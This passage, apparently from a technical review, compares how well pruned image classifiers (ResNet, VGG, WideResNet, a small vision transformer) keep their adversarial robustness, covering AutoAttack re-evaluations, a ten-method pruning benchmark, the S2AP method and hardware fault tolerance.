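| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 90% | 41.83% | 36.90% | 4.93 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.75% | 35.70% | 7.05 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.37% | 44.07% | −0.70 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 95% | 44.17% | 43.00% | 1.17 |
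| ADMM, VGG-16 | 90% | 43.56% | 40.50% | 3.06 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 95% | 43.96% | 38.20% | 5.76 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 55.20% | 52.80% | 2.40 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 95% | 54.20% | 50.90% | 3.30 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 90% | 49.50% | 46.70% | 2.80 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 95% | 48.70% | 45.10% | 3.60 |

Eleven of the 12 networks were less robust than reported. The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Some of the smaller drops could therefore be due to the choice of images, but the ATMC drops are too large for that.

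The drop was also larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% in all six pairs. The reported figures, which came from weaker attacks, therefore understate the harm from the additional pruning. In those figures, going from 90% to 95% made almost no difference on average, and three of the six networks improved. Under AutoAttack, all six got worse, by 1.7 points on average.

Piras and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the dense networks, so their table can't show whether robustness is overestimated more for pruned networks than for the dense originals. Sehwag and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a dense VGG-16 and a 95% sparse version pruned with HYDRA. Robust accuracy was 48.3% for the dense network, 3.6 points lower than under PGD, and 44.8% for the pruned one, 3.7 points lower. The stronger attack barely changed the gap between them, which is some evidence that HYDRA's pruned networks aren't overestimated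 more.

### A benchmark of ten methods

In a 2024 survey of more than 50 papers, Piras and colleagues found 26 methods designed to keep a pruned network robust. Fifteen prune after training, six before it and five during it. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, and none had a full robustness curve from a minimum-norm attack. HYDRA came closest, with PGD results at a few perturbation budgets.

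Piras and colleagues then pruned ResNet18 and VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with the ten methods whose code they could use. All ten can remove individual weights, which they tested at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. Four can also remove whole filters, which they tested at 50%, 75% and 90%. This gave 168 combinations, although training failed for some on SVHN. They ran AutoAttack on the full test sets at 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after individual weights were pruned, and that of the dense parent where they report it.

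| Method | How it prunes | Dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Learns scores and a sparsity for each layer | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | Removes and restores weights during training | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | Learns scores | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| ADMM | Shrinks weights, then removes the smallest | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
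| RobustBird | Finds a sparse network early in training | – | 43.4% | 44.6% | 37.1% |
| TwinRep | Trains each weight as a product of two numbers | – | 42.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |
| Li and co-authors | Prunes after brief training, then restarts | – | 41.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% |
| MAD | Estimates each weight's effect on adversarial loss | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| PwoA | Uses ADMM, then imitates the dense network | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
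| RST | Selects weights in an untrained network | – | 14.3% | 16.8% | 15.2% |

For the five methods with a dense parent, robust accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points at 90% sparsity, 4.6 at 95% and 10.8 at 99%. With VGG16 included, the pruned network was less robust than its parent in 29 of 30 CIFAR-10 comparisons. The exception was a VGG16 pruned to 90% with HYDRA, whose robust accuracy was 1.0 point higher than its parent's. Removing filters lowered robust accuracy in all 18 comparisons with a parent.

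Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the loss of robustness. At 99% sparsity, the HARP ResNet18 classified 83.1% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 81.3% for its parent, but its robust accuracy was 4.0 points lower. Training often raises one kind of accuracy while lowering the other, so the fine-tuning may account for part of this change. Fine-tuning a dense network in the same way would have shown how much.

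Results on SVHN were less consistent. The HARP ResNet18 scored 3.3 points above its parent at 90% sparsity and 3.9 above at 95%, but 7.7 below at 99%. Piras and colleagues had trouble training several networks on this data set and based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, their versions of MAD and RST scored about 5 and 15 points below the published results, so the table may rank these methods too low.

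HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. Both choose a separate sparsity for each layer, and Piras and colleagues think this explains their lead. It could matter because layers differ greatly in size. The first layer typically has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 in total. Removing 99% of the weights in every layer would leave the first layer with 17, so at least 47 of its filters would be empty, while a layer with two million weights would still have 20,000.

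To test this idea, Piras and colleagues used plain magnitude pruning with two ways of dividing the sparsity among layers. One removed the same share from each layer, and the other used LAMP, a quick rule that gives each layer its own share. LAMP raised robust accuracy by 2.4 to 6.9 points. At 99% sparsity, it raised the ResNet18's robust accuracy from 30.0% to 37.0%, ahead of five of the ten specialised methods. Few of the surveyed papers compare their method with such a simple rule, so it is often unclear how much their more complicated criteria contribute.

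### The ranking changes with the budget

The benchmark also includes robustness curves. Piras and colleagues ran FMN on CIFAR-10 networks pruned with HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird, with 90%, 95% and 99% of the weights removed. They used the HO-FMN procedure to tune the attack separately for each network on 2,048 images, then measured distances on the remaining test images.

The curves cross, with HARP the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird usually ahead in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA ahead at large budgets. Someone who looked only at 8/255 would choose FlyingBird, although HARP or HYDRA is better at most budgets. Researchers commonly train and test at 8/255, so FlyingBird's lead there could be another case of training that fits a network to its test budget, but the curves don't establish this.

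HARP's lead at small budgets is unsurprising, because a robustness curve starts at the network's accuracy on unperturbed images. For ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, that accuracy was 83.4% for HARP, 80.7% for FlyingBird and 76.7% for HYDRA. HYDRA's lead at large budgets means that more images are very far from its decision boundary, even though it also misclassifies more unperturbed images.

These differences can't be credited to the pruning methods alone, because the HARP and HYDRA networks were pruned from different parents. The parents had different training recipes, and their robust accuracies were 2.6 points apart. Their curves may already have crossed before pruning. Piras and colleagues don't plot any dense networks, so we can use their curves to rank pruned networks against each other, but not to see which distances pruning shortened.

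### Making the choice of weights more stable

Methods that learn scores have a weakness at the cut-off. Suppose two of four weights can stay and their scores are 0.50, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.10. Lowering the second score by 0.02 replaces the second weight with the third, which may change the network's robustness abruptly. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tried to find scores for which such small changes do little harm:

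$$\min_s\ \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\ \hat{\mathcal{L}}\big(w\odot M(s+z,k)\big).$$

Here s contains the scores, M selects the weights with the k highest scores, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the loss on adversarial examples. The perturbation z changes the scores, not the image, and γ limits its size in each layer $l$ to between 0.1% and 0.75% of the size of that layer's scores. At each step, S2AP adds z to the scores to increase the loss, calculates the gradient there, uses it to update the scores, and then removes z. After pruning, it fine-tunes the remaining weights, perturbing them in a similar way.

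Piras and colleagues tested S2AP, an addition to existing methods, with HARP and HYDRA. The table gives AutoAttack results at 8/255 for HARP on CIFAR-10. In the rows marked "before fine-tuning", the networks' remaining weights have the same values as in the dense network.

| Network and method | Dense | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP before fine-tuning | 49.4% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 49.0% | 41.0% |
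| ResNet18, HARP with S2AP before fine-tuning | 49.4% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18, HARP | 49.4% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.2% |
| ResNet18, HARP with S2AP | 49.4% | 50.1% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 43.0% |
| VGG16, HARP before fine-tuning | 45.1% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 40.2% | 24.2% |
| VGG16, HARP with S2AP before fine-tuning | 45.1% | 42.8% | 42.1% | 39.1% | 36.4% |
| VGG16, HARP | 45.1% | 45.2% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
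| VGG16, HARP with S2AP | 45.1% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

S2AP raised robust accuracy in 23 of the 24 fine-tuned CIFAR-10 comparisons, which also cover HYDRA and a WideResNet. The average gain was 0.7 points and the largest was 1.3. On SVHN, it lowered robust accuracy in four of 24 comparisons, and some changes were too large and irregular to mean much. For example, a WideResNet pruned with HYDRA had a robust accuracy of 44.0% at 95% sparsity and 31.2% at 99%, while with S2AP it had 38.9% and 42.4%. Piras and colleagues chose γ by the robust accuracy it produced, which slightly favours S2AP. S2AP increased the computation in the pruning step by between 6% and 18%.

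The rows before fine-tuning separate the effect of choosing which weights to keep from the effect of later training. HARP removed 95% of ResNet18's weights with almost no loss of robust accuracy, without changing the rest. VGG16 lost 3 to 5 points at the same sparsities and recovered them in fine-tuning. S2AP made its biggest difference in VGG16 at 99% sparsity, where it raised robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.2% to 36.4%, but after fine-tuning the gain was less than a point.

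These results are much better than those in the 2024 benchmark, where a ResNet18 pruned to 90% with HARP had 45.4% robust accuracy, 4 points below its parent. The same combination has 49.5% here and matches its parent, which was about as robust as the benchmark's. The difference between the two runs is several times S2AP's average gain, so it probably comes from the training. A single pruned network is therefore poor evidence of how much robustness a pruning method can preserve. The S2AP networks also had 100 more rounds of adversarial training than their dense parents, with a technique the parents didn't receive, so their small gains over the parents don't show that sparsity helped.

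On ImageNet, pruning still greatly reduced robust accuracy at high sparsity. The dense ResNet50 had 36.8% robust accuracy, and HARP with S2AP kept 34.6% at 80% sparsity, 25.6% at 90% and 15.8% at 99%. Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer for CIFAR-10, which they believe is the first time adversarial pruning has been applied to a vision transformer. Adding S2AP to HYDRA raised the transformer's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 27.9% at 20% sparsity. All these figures measure accuracy against perturbations up to a fixed size, not the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction.

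### When weights fail after pruning

Hardware faults can also remove weights from a network on a chip. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated faults that fix random weights at zero, which amounts to random pruning without fine-tuning. They used a small adversarially trained MNIST network and attacked its inputs with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Without faults, accuracy under attack was 91.2% before pruning and 89.6% with 80% of the weights pruned. When faults disabled 40% of the remaining weights, accuracy under attack fell to 60.5% for the unpruned network and 54.8% for the 80%-pruned network, but only to 81.1% for a network with 40% of its weights pruned. Over five runs, the standard deviation for the unpruned network was 30 percentage points, so the results don't show that moderate pruning protects against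 faults. The study measured tolerance to changes in the weights, not the distance between an image and the decision boundary.
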